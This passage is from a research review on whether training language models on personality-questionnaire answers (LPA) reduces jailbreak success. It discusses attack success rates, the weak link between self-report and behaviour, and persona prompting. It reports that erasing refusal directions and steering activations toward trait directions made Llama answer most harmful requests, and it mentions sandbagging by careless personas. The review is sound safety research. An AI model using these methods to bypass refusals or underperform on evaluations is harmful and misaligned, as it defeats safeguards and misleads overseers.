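LPA may still have made a weak tendency to refuse in Mistral much stronger. Before LPA, the model did not give a harmful answer to 21% of the direct requests. Some of those replies may have been poor attempts, but others were probably refusals. The remaining ASR of 33% fits this account, since a model with less refusal to amplify would still answer many plain requests. That rate also fits Merzouk and colleagues' view that eight training steps were too few.

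Llama 2's results are evidence against a simple relationship between earlier refusal training and LPA's effect. Before LPA, Llama 2 refused direct requests more reliably than any of the other models, yet it gained the least in Le and colleagues' tests. If LPA worked mainly by building on existing refusals, Llama 2 should have been among the easiest models to protect from jailbreaks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Llama 2's system prompt and number of training steps differed from Llama 3's.

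Merzouk and colleagues conclude from the Mistral result that the effect does not depend on a particular instruction-tuning recipe. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that personality items can create refusal in a model that has none, which replacing refusal data would require.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test LPA on a model that was never deliberately trained to refuse. Kim and Kim used base models because earlier instruction tuning would have made it harder to see the effect of their own data. Researchers could likewise take the base version of Mistral 7B, teach it to follow instructions from about 1,000 ordinary examples with every refusal removed, and measure its ASR before and after LPA. A large fall in ASR, with little loss of ability or increase in over-refusal, would be the first good evidence that personality items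 can replace harm data. If ASR hardly changed, the gains on other models would probably depend on their earlier safety training. Pre-training text contains some refusals, so no ordinary base model is entirely free of them, but it has not had the deliberate refusal training that developers hope to avoid.

The irrelevant items in Merzouk and colleagues' study still described traits, and it is unclear whether the model learned to accept or reject them. A stricter control would use 66 neutral statements of similar length that are unrelated to personality, such as "I prefer rivers to lakes", all paired with "I do not agree with this statement". With the same adversary and number of steps, the content of the statements would be the only important difference from standard LPA. If ASR fell just as far with as little damage, the traits would be unnecessary.

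Such a control matters because harmless training data can change a model's safety by itself. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) reports the opposite effect. Neither finding concerns adversarial training on a handful of statements, so they are little help in predicting the neutral control's result.

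Researchers could measure whether LPA moves a model's activations along the direction linked to refusal, and whether it does so only for harmful requests or also for harmless ones. As a precedent, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* compared Llama 2 with two adversarially trained versions by calculating how activations differed within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after latent adversarial training, compared with about 54% in the original model.

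In the same study, erasing each model's own refusal direction left the LAT model refusing only 17% of harmful requests and the original model 20%, while a version trained with disturbances to its embeddings refused 38%. LAT can therefore reorganise refusal inside a model and still leave that refusal dependent on a direction that an attacker with access to the activations can remove. It is unknown whether LPA has the same effect, because the study covered only Llama 2 and involved no training on personality items.

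If erasing the starting model's refusal direction removed LPA's whole advantage, the gain must depend on that direction. This would not refute the trait explanation, because a more decent persona might decline requests through the ordinary refusal mechanism. The comparison would be most useful if it included the neutral-statement control. If LPA and the control moved activations along the refusal direction by the same amount, traits would add nothing to the explanation. If only LPA moved them, and mainly for harmful requests, the content of the items would have to be responsible.

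According to the trait explanation, LPA changes the model's character, and the new character leads the model to decline harmful requests. The two LPA studies measured the outcome through ASR, over-refusal and utility, but did not establish whether the trained models had become more conscientious or agreeable in everyday tasks. If a model refuses more harmful requests but is no more careful, honest or considerate elsewhere, it would be hard to say that it has acquired better traits.

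## Whether questionnaire answers predict what a model does

Latent personality alignment (LPA) trains a model to give particular answers to questionnaire items. For this to improve the model's character, and not just its answers, how the model describes itself must be related to how it acts. Psychologists have debated this relationship in people since the 1960s. In language models, most recent studies have found it weak or absent, at least for the Big Five.

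### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people. The psychologist Walter Mischel made this criticism famous in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), arguing that behaviour depends far more on the situation than trait theories assumed. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At that correlation, if both are normally distributed, a person above the median on the trait has a 56% chance of being above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

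Seymour Epstein gave the classic reply in 1979. One act is as poor a measure of someone's behaviour as one item is of a trait, so researchers should average over many acts. If a trait has a correlation of $r$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, its correlation with their average is

$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\,\bar r}}$$

If a questionnaire score correlates with single acts at $r = 0.20$, and the acts correlate with each other at an average of $\bar r = 0.15$, the score's correlation with the average of several acts rises to 0.35 for five acts and 0.46 for twenty. It cannot exceed 0.52 for any number of acts.

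The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over hundreds of requests, so a trait could predict it fairly well while predicting the answer to any single request badly. A good average offers little protection against attackers, because they look for the one situation in which the model acts out of character.

Questions about a specific act predict that act better than questions about broad traits do. Researchers using the Theory of Planned Behavior ask people about their attitude to a specific act, what they think others expect, how much control they have over it, and whether they intend to do it. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.47 between stated intention and behaviour in people. They contrast a Big Five statement, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with one about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

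### Behavioural tests of the Big Five

Some of the same researchers had already tested the Big Five on models in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). They gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association test measured implicit social bias. In the honesty task, the models answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. In the sycophancy task, they answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

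Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreeableness matched the predicted direction more often than any other trait, in 62% of all its associations, but its margin of error included 50%. One model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen, was clearly above chance, at 82%.

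This was a hard test because the questionnaires and the tasks took place in separate conversations, and because broad traits predict specific acts only weakly. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, giving the questions and tasks both in the same conversation and in separate ones. They used similar tasks and tested 11 models, each under about 54 combinations of settings such as the system prompt and the randomness of its output. For each model, they checked whether the combinations that changed its answers also changed its behaviour.

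The Big Five predicted nothing. Even the best trait for each task had a correlation of at most 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, fewer than the four or so that chance alone would produce, and two of the three ran in the wrong direction. The specific questions did much better, but mainly within one conversation:

| Behaviour | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
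|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The answers seem to have influenced sycophancy directly. The questions ask a model to evaluate a policy, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy they have just evaluated. When the questions were asked in a different conversation, the models gave similar answers, but their sycophancy no longer matched its earlier pattern at all.

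Honesty is the most encouraging case, since most of the correlation remained after the separation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training shaped both the answers and the behaviour. The correlation for implicit bias also remained, but the more strongly a model stated an intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. The researchers had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Still, anyone who relied on the answers would have mistaken the most biased conditions for the least biased.

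Across separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation. The correlation for Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Changing the system prompt or the randomness of the output may hardly change a model's character, which would leave little for a trait score to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also assigned each model 30 different characters. The models' self-descriptions became more stable from one conversation to the next, but no model's behaviour came to match them. Han and colleagues had similarly found that telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

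A model's self-description can also stay the same while the behaviour it describes weakens. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models told to play a character with a pronounced trait rated themselves almost the same at turn 6 and turn 18 of a conversation, but observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the trait dropped over the same turns.

### Comparisons between models

Different models differ more from one another than one model does under different settings, so self-reports are more likely to predict behavior when compared across models. Writing the questionnaire for language models also removes the objection that the Big Five was designed for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as unnecessary refusal and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered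 every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, all with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300. Three language models rated the full set, though none of them rated answers from its own developer's models.

| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
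|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. People rated guardedness, the factor closest to safety, more reliably than any other factor, so unreliable ratings can't explain the result. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. With only 25 models, the margin of error for the guardedness correlation runs from −0.49 to 0.16, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

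Lee and colleagues' 2024 multiple-choice test, TRAIT, asks about concrete situations instead of asking a model to describe itself, but choosing from a list is still different from acting. Contreras also included some scenario questions. Their ranking of the models was unrelated to the ranking from direct self-descriptions of the same tendencies, so at least one of the two formats must be a poor measure.

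In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and let models answer in their own words. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters preferred waiting, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

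Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with the advice they gave in dilemmas. They reworded the questionnaire items to be about giving advice, so that the models rated the same kind of behaviour that the dilemmas tested. For the comparison, they used only dilemmas that divided human raters, so that no answer was obvious. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two results are hard to compare, because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of a particular set of dilemmas. The ranking of the models is better evidence, and self-reports often failed to predict that too.

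Some evidence does link a model's traits to its behavior. Serapio-García and colleagues changed models' traits by prompting, and the changes carried over to tasks such as writing social media posts, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*, describes a study of three models in which agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. One possible explanation is that style and cooperation are closer to what the questionnaire items describe than calibrated confidence or resistance to a user's opinion are. Refusing a harmful request is even further from those items, because it means not cooperating with the user.

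### How much the scores depend on the test

An unstable questionnaire score can't predict much about what a model does. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected over two million answers to questionnaires on the Big Five and the Dark Triad for *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They put the same questions in 250 different orders, with the models set to give their most likely answer each time. Larger models were more consistent, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering made the answers vary more. Rewriting the items for language models, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers more stable.

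The figure of 0.3 is for individual questions, but a trait score averages several. If the errors were independent, the average of nine questions would vary by only about 0.1. But changing the order may push related answers in the same direction, in which case averaging would help less.

Other studies found steadier profiles because they varied different things. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models described themselves fairly consistently when researchers questioned each one ten times in German. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found that including the earlier conversation made the answers of seven models more consistent. Tosato and colleagues saw the same effect in models with at least 50 billion parameters, but found that including the conversation made smaller models less consistent.

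The language of the test also matters. GPT-4o's answers to a personality questionnaire varied significantly across six languages, including English, Hebrew and Turkish, as UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* reports. There is little other evidence. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which tests 22 models on Russian-language questionnaires, describes stability across languages as largely unexplored. LPA's training items are in English, so it would be worth testing whether its effect carries over to harmful requests in other languages.

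Merzouk and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which personality scores calculated from activations were more stable than scores from prompted answers. They take this as support for intervening on activations, as LPA does. But a stable measurement may still predict behavior poorly, as with Contreras's highly reliable questionnaire.

A more basic problem is that the scores may not reflect traits at all. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item IPIP questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of items worded towards and away from each trait. People who agree with items worded towards a trait tend to disagree with items worded away from it. Before reverse-scoring, the correlation between the average ratings of the two sets ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people, but from 0.61 to 0.81 in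 the models. Models that gave high ratings to "I worry about things" also tended to give high ratings to "I keep my cool".

A general preference for one end of the scale accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation, where $\rho$ is this correlation. For neuroticism, that is 84% in the models and 9% in people. Such a preference also makes reliability misleadingly high. The models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with nearly all items worded in one direction, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales.

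These percentages describe differences between models, so they would also be high if all the models had similar traits. The panel included many small models, five of which gave the same answer to every item. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person.

### Why models score as agreeable and conscientious

Language models, like people, tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable answering. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha compares the effect to an average person suddenly pretending to have a more desirable personality than 85% of the population, a shift of about one standard deviation. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* explains that the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled them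 and reversed their direction, so memorised answers and a habit of agreeing can't account for all of it.

Salecha and colleagues think the cause is probably the final stage of training, in which people choose the answers they prefer. Raters tend to reward polite, careful and calm text, and a model that produces such text will describe itself in similar terms. In the Mainz study, the models presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants did. LPA trains these three traits. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models described themselves even more favourably, with some descriptions outside the usual human range.

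Post-training may not affect all three traits equally. When Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism distinguished the tuned models, but conscientiousness did not. Lee and colleagues had found that tuning raised conscientiousness. Both results can be true because Han and colleagues tested whether conscientiousness helped identify a tuned model once the other traits were known. Conscientiousness could rise after tuning without making that identification any easier.

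A model's socially desirable answers may be partly true, because the training that teaches it to describe itself as considerate also rewards considerate replies. But the model can learn the description separately from the behaviour. Contreras suggests this may explain the result on guardedness, since post-training may teach every model to call itself careful, however careful it actually is.

A questionnaire can therefore reveal little about what LPA does. If the starting model already rejects "I insult people", its answer can't improve much, whether or not the model actually insults people.

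### What weak prediction implies for training

Training on questionnaire answers could still change behaviour. The studies above test whether models, or versions of one model, that answer differently also behave differently. LPA changes the weights, which produce both the answers and the behaviour, so the effect of training need not match any existing correlation between the two.

Suppose a model's questionnaire score $a$ and its conduct $c$ are

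$$a = s + u, \qquad c = s + v$$

Here $s$ is a disposition that affects both self-description and conduct, $u$ affects only self-description, and $v$ affects only conduct. If the three vary independently between models, with variances of 0.1 for $s$ and 0.9 for each of the others, the correlation between score and conduct is 0.10, about as low as Contreras's average. If training then raises the score by 2 points, half through $s$ and half through $u$, conduct improves by 1 point despite the low correlation. If only a tenth of the increase came through $s$, conduct would improve by 0.2 points.

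For actual training, the important quantity is the relationship between two gradients. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the answers, the loss on conduct changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{conduct}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{answers}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{conduct}}$$

Each gradient shows how its loss changes with the weights. Training on the answers improves conduct if the two gradients point in similar directions, has no immediate effect on it if they are at right angles, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. As the result for implicit bias shows, answers and behaviour can share a cause and still move in opposite directions.

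The persona experiments don't settle the question either, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged. But in the Pangolin experiment, a model learned to answer in German from statements about an assistant, which is direct evidence that training on descriptions can change a model's behavior. The fall in ASR after LPA also shows that training on questionnaire answers can change how a model handles harmful requests, whether or not the traits are responsible.

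### Training on the test

A model's questionnaire answers are informative only if it wasn't trained on the same questions. LPA directly rewards a model for rejecting the sentence "I take advantage of others", so a low score on that item after training would show only that the training had worked as programmed. Neither LPA study reports personality scores after training, and scores on the training items would not have been much use.

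Other items from the IPIP would be better. Positive ones in particular could reveal whether a model trained only on negative items had simply learned to reject everything, and Meyer and colleagues' method gives a way to check. On a five-point scale with midpoint 3, let $\bar R_+$ and $\bar R_-$ be a model's average ratings of positive and negative items, before any reversal. The estimates of its trait and of its bias are

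$$\hat\theta = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_+ - \bar R_-), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_+ + \bar R_-) - 3$$

Two imaginary models after training on negative agreeableness items might look like this:

| | Positive items | Negative items | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as agreeable | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Rejects almost every statement | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 | −1.8 |

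Both models would get the best possible score if only the negative items were counted, but the positive items show that the second model has learned little more than to say no.

Even the first model might only have learned to describe itself favourably. New items can't rule this out, because the desirable answer is usually obvious. Rewording the items as scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem, since the better option may be just as obvious.

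A convincing test would therefore have to measure behavior in conversations that contain no questionnaire. For conscientiousness, researchers could give the model long, tedious tasks and check whether it finishes them and reports its own mistakes. For agreeableness, they could have a user be rude or ask for help in a dispute with someone else. They should run the same tests on the starting model and a version trained to reject neutral statements. People should rate at least some of the answers, because relying only on automated judges could make a model's description of itself look more accurate than it is. On responsiveness, Contreras found that self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people.

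## Setting traits by prompt and by activation steering

Researchers can test whether a trait affects a model's safety by setting the trait on purpose and seeing whether safety changes. This is more direct than comparing the model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour, which can't show causation. They set the trait by describing a character in the prompt, or by activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Both methods can show whether a model becomes safer as it becomes more conscientious or agreeable, but not what training on traits would do, because they leave the weights unchanged. So far, undesirable traits have usually made models less safe, while desirable ones have helped little, and steering one model towards desirable traits made it answer most harmful requests.

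### Graded adjectives

The usual prompting method comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who published a later version of their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They took adjectives that mark the high or low end of a trait, put a qualifier such as "a little", "very" or "extremely" before each, and joined them into a self-description. Researchers can set the same trait at several levels by changing the qualifier.

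Fitz and colleagues used the same method with 104 pairs of adjectives, adding "extremely" to the adjectives for both ends of each trait. Their description of low conscientiousness begins "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible". For a medium setting, they told the model to be neither high nor low in the trait. They gave these descriptions to GPT-4.1 and four open models, then gave the models multiple-choice tests of knowledge, truthfulness and moral judgement.

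The descriptions changed the models' questionnaire scores as intended. GPT-4.1 rated its conscientiousness at 4.05 out of 5 without a description, 5.00 with the high-conscientiousness description and 1.10 with the low-conscientiousness one. This mainly confirms that the model understood the prompt, since the questionnaire and the adjectives describe the same traits. Setting one trait also changed others. The low-agreeableness description raised GPT-4.1's psychopathy score from 1.33 to 4.56 and lowered its conscientiousness to 2.68.

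### Large losses and small gains

Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness lowered the scores of "all three models" by 20 to 40 points on safety tasks. Their detailed results fully support this only for GPT-4.1, which lost 39 points on TruthfulQA and 26 to 34 on each part of ETHICS, the test of moral judgement. Llama 3 70B lost 28 points on TruthfulQA but between 5 and 29 on the parts of ETHICS. Llama 4 Maverick lost at most 12 points on any of these tests.

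Low agreeableness had a more consistent effect. The table shows percentage-point changes on the commonsense part of ETHICS and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Model | Low conscientiousness: ethics | Low conscientiousness: MMLU | Low agreeableness: ethics | Low agreeableness: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −32.7 | −16.8 | −30.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | −21.8 | −8.0 | −28.6 | −4.4 |
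| Llama 3 8B | −11.7 | −4.6 | −20.0 | −10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.8 | −2.7 | −20.2 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.5 | −1.1 | −32.0 | −1.8 |

After reading a description of low agreeableness, all five models lost at least 20 points on commonsense ethics, and four kept nearly all their general knowledge. But the description includes the words "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", so a model that then picks immoral answers is following instructions. The result doesn't show that ordinary disagreeableness, such as a habit of contradicting people, leads to immoral choices.

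Desirable traits did little to improve ethics scores. High conscientiousness raised scores on the part of ETHICS about duties by 3.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B, but it lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score by 5.8 points and hardly affected the other two models. High agreeableness changed commonsense ethics scores by between −3.4 and +3.6 points. The models' self-reported conscientiousness and agreeableness were already fairly high, so these traits had less room to rise than to fall. The ethics scores had plenty of room to rise, though, so a ceiling on the test can't explain the small gains.

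The most virtuous personality profile didn't produce the most truthful answers either. When Fitz and colleagues told the models to be average on all five traits, TruthfulQA scores rose in every model, by 2 to 12 points. High conscientiousness changed the scores by at most about 2 points in either direction, and high extraversion lowered them in all five models.

### Unsafe or only careless?

A model that plays a careless person may answer test questions carelessly, which would lower its score on almost anything. Suppose it guesses on a share $q$ of the questions and otherwise answers as usual. If its normal score is $s$ and guessing scores $g$, its new score is

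$$s' = (1-q)\,s + q\,g$$

GPT-4.1's MMLU score fell from 84.6% to 67.8% when it was set to low conscientiousness. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so if guessing explains the drop, the fraction of questions guessed, $q$, is about 0.28. In the commonsense ethics test, the model judges whether an act is wrong, and guessing scores about 50%. The same amount of guessing would lower its score there from 71.4% to 65%. The actual score was 38.7%, which is worse than guessing on every question, so the model must often have recognised the expected answer and chosen the other one. It played the role well, but this doesn't show what it would do if someone asked it for help with a crime.

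Another result suggests that the model was acting. Fitz and colleagues' Dark Triad profile combined low conscientiousness with other traits. With this profile, GPT-4.1 rated its conscientiousness at 1.17, almost as low as with the low-conscientiousness prompt alone, but its MMLU score was very different, at a near-normal 83.7%. Perhaps the adjectives about laziness and negligence strongly affected the answers only when the description contained no competing traits.

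The effect of conscientiousness persists when the prompts are reworded. Fitz and colleagues rewrote them in poetic, academic and childlike tones and changed the order of the adjectives. On average, prompting for low conscientiousness still gave scores 14 points lower on commonsense ethics and 4 points lower on MMLU than prompting for high conscientiousness.

Their abstract also counts lower scores on WMDP as a loss of safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, so a lower score means the model displayed less dangerous knowledge. GPT-4.1's score on the biology part fell from 86.0% to 70.4%, close to what guessing on 28% of the questions would produce. This drop isn't a gain in safety either, because the model still has the knowledge and shows it again when the prompt is removed. A careless persona could therefore make a hazardous model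 look harmless in testing, which Fitz and colleagues describe as a form of sandbagging, or underperforming on a test.

### Harmful requests under pressure

Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli (2025) tested safety more directly in *Bullying the Machine*. They had one language model press another for harmful information over five rounds of conversation. The attacking model used psychological pressure such as mockery, guilt and threats, or simply repeated its request. The other model played a character with one Big Five trait raised or lowered. A conversation counted as unsafe if an automated judge flagged any of the replies.

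With 50 harmful requests and four models, low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high extraversion generally led to more unsafe conversations. High agreeableness and high conscientiousness led to markedly fewer, which is the best evidence from prompting that desirable traits can improve safety. When Xu and colleagues used all 520 requests in AdvBench, they tested only the low settings, and the pattern became less regular. These are the percentages of unsafe conversations when the attacker simply repeated the request:

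| Model | Unmodified character | Low agreeableness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 49.0 | 4.2 | 37.5 |

Gemma became far safer when playing a disagreeable character, while Mistral became less safe. When the attacker used mockery instead, low agreeableness made Gemma slightly less safe and Mistral slightly safer.

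Agreeableness may have inconsistent effects because it combines concern for others with willingness to cooperate. Someone low in agreeableness cares less about the victims of a crime but is also less inclined to do what a stranger asks. Lowering a model's agreeableness can therefore make it either more or less likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Good traits against a neutral prompt

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Persona Non Grata*. They wrote 25 trait profiles and tested each on about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including cybersecurity, violence and medical advice. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, classified the answers. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent for the prompted profiles closest to the traits that latent personality alignment (LPA) trains, and for the two opposite profiles.

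| Prompted profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4 | 19.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| High agreeableness | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| The same, with low neuroticism | 14.7 | 47.8 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
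| Low conscientiousness | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |

Undesirable traits raised ASR on every model. The profiles also ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. But desirable traits rarely lowered ASR below its level with the neutral prompt. High agreeableness lowered ASR slightly on Llama and Gemma but raised it on both Qwen models, and high conscientiousness raised it on all four.

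The comparison with the neutral prompt may make the desirable traits look worse than they are. The neutral prompt describes the model as "a helpful AI assistant", while the published examples of the other prompts begin "You are a person who". Part of the rise in ASR may therefore come from dropping the assistant role. A prompt describing an average person with no pronounced traits would separate this effect from the effect of the traits.

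The sixth profile in the table combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and emotional stability, which is exactly the combination that LPA trains. On Gemma and the larger Qwen model, it was about as dangerous as low conscientiousness. The traits themselves probably did not cause this, because none of them raised ASR nearly as much alone, and neither did high conscientiousness and high agreeableness together. Li and colleagues call this profile "Calm Authority", and the wording of its prompt may have mattered more than its trait levels. Either way, setting all three traits in the desirable direction does not guarantee safe behaviour.

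Prompting with examples of behaviour was safer than prompting with descriptions on some models. When Li and colleagues added five harmless sample dialogues in character, the average attack success rate (ASR) across the trait profiles fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. On the smaller Qwen model, it fell only from 25.2% to 22.5%. The traits may not have caused these drops, since sample dialogues without any character lowered Llama's ASR to 2.8%.

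### How to compute a trait direction

Activation steering avoids the wording of a character description altogether. To find a direction for conscientiousness, Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in a pair matched in length, topic and grammar, but one expressed high conscientiousness and the other low. They ran both through the model, recorded the activations at a given layer, and averaged the differences:

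$$v = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right), \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the high and low sentences of pair $i$. Dividing by the length $\|v\|$ gives every trait direction a length of 1. While the model answers a request, the program replaces its activation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\sum_t d_t\,\hat v_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering, and $d_t$ is $+1$ to raise trait $t$ and $-1$ to lower it. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for the high sentences and (1, 1) for the low ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 1, steering towards the trait would change an activation of (2, 2) to (2.6, 2.8), and steering away from it would give (1.4, 1.2).

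Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, used an early version of this method to change models' safety. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types along four scales. Moving a model from "judging" to "perceiving" improved its performance by about 43% on a privacy test and 10% on a fairness test, relative to its starting scores, but made toxicity worse.

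Those results don't favour the traits that LPA trains. Zhang and colleagues associate the judging type with conscientiousness, yet moving models away from it improved privacy and fairness. They also found that models with more of the "feeling" trait, which they link to agreeableness, were easier to jailbreak. The evidence is thin, because it comes from small models and a questionnaire they answered so inconsistently that the researchers had to average 30 attempts. Still, it showed early on that one trait can improve one kind of safety and harm another.

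### The prosocial reversal

Li and colleagues steered eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B at a strength of 1 and got results almost opposite to those from prompting.

| Profile on Llama 3.1 8B | ASR when prompted | ASR when steered |
|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% |
| Combined Dark Triad | 31.3% | 66.2% |
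| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |

High conscientiousness combined with high agreeableness was among the safest profiles when set by prompt but the most dangerous when set by steering. Steering raised its ASR in all eight areas, to 98% for cybersecurity and 100% for violence. The answers were coherent and well organised, so the high ASR wasn't just a result of the judge misreading garbled text.

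To check whether the results differed simply because steering was stronger than prompting, Li and colleagues varied the steering strength from 0.25 to 2 on five profiles. At 0.25, the average ASR was only 11.3%, but the profiles still ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting, with a correlation of −0.90. They also had another language model rate how strongly Llama expressed the intended traits in answers to 50 everyday questions. Of the five strengths tested, a strength of 1 matched the effect of prompting best on average. For the conscientious and agreeable profile alone, 0.75 would have been a slightly closer match, but the difference is too small to explain a rise from 4% to 82%.

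The reversal is therefore real on this model, but it may not be specific to prosocial traits. Steering towards high openness gave an ASR of 81.0%, nearly the same as the conscientious and agreeable profile. Steering any of the traits in either direction made Llama less safe than it was under the neutral prompt, where its ASR was about 3%.

| Trait | ASR, steered high | ASR, steered low | High minus low | Cosine with refusal |
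|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | +40.3 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | +47.7 | −0.17 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | −14.5 | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | +27.0 | −0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | −53.8 | +0.07 |

Some of the damage probably comes from disturbing the activations at all, and the rest from the particular direction. Adding random directions of the same length would help separate the two, but Li and colleagues report no such test. If random directions also raised ASR to around 50%, the reversal would be weaker evidence about conscientiousness and would suggest instead that Llama's refusals are fragile.

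### Trait directions and the refusal direction

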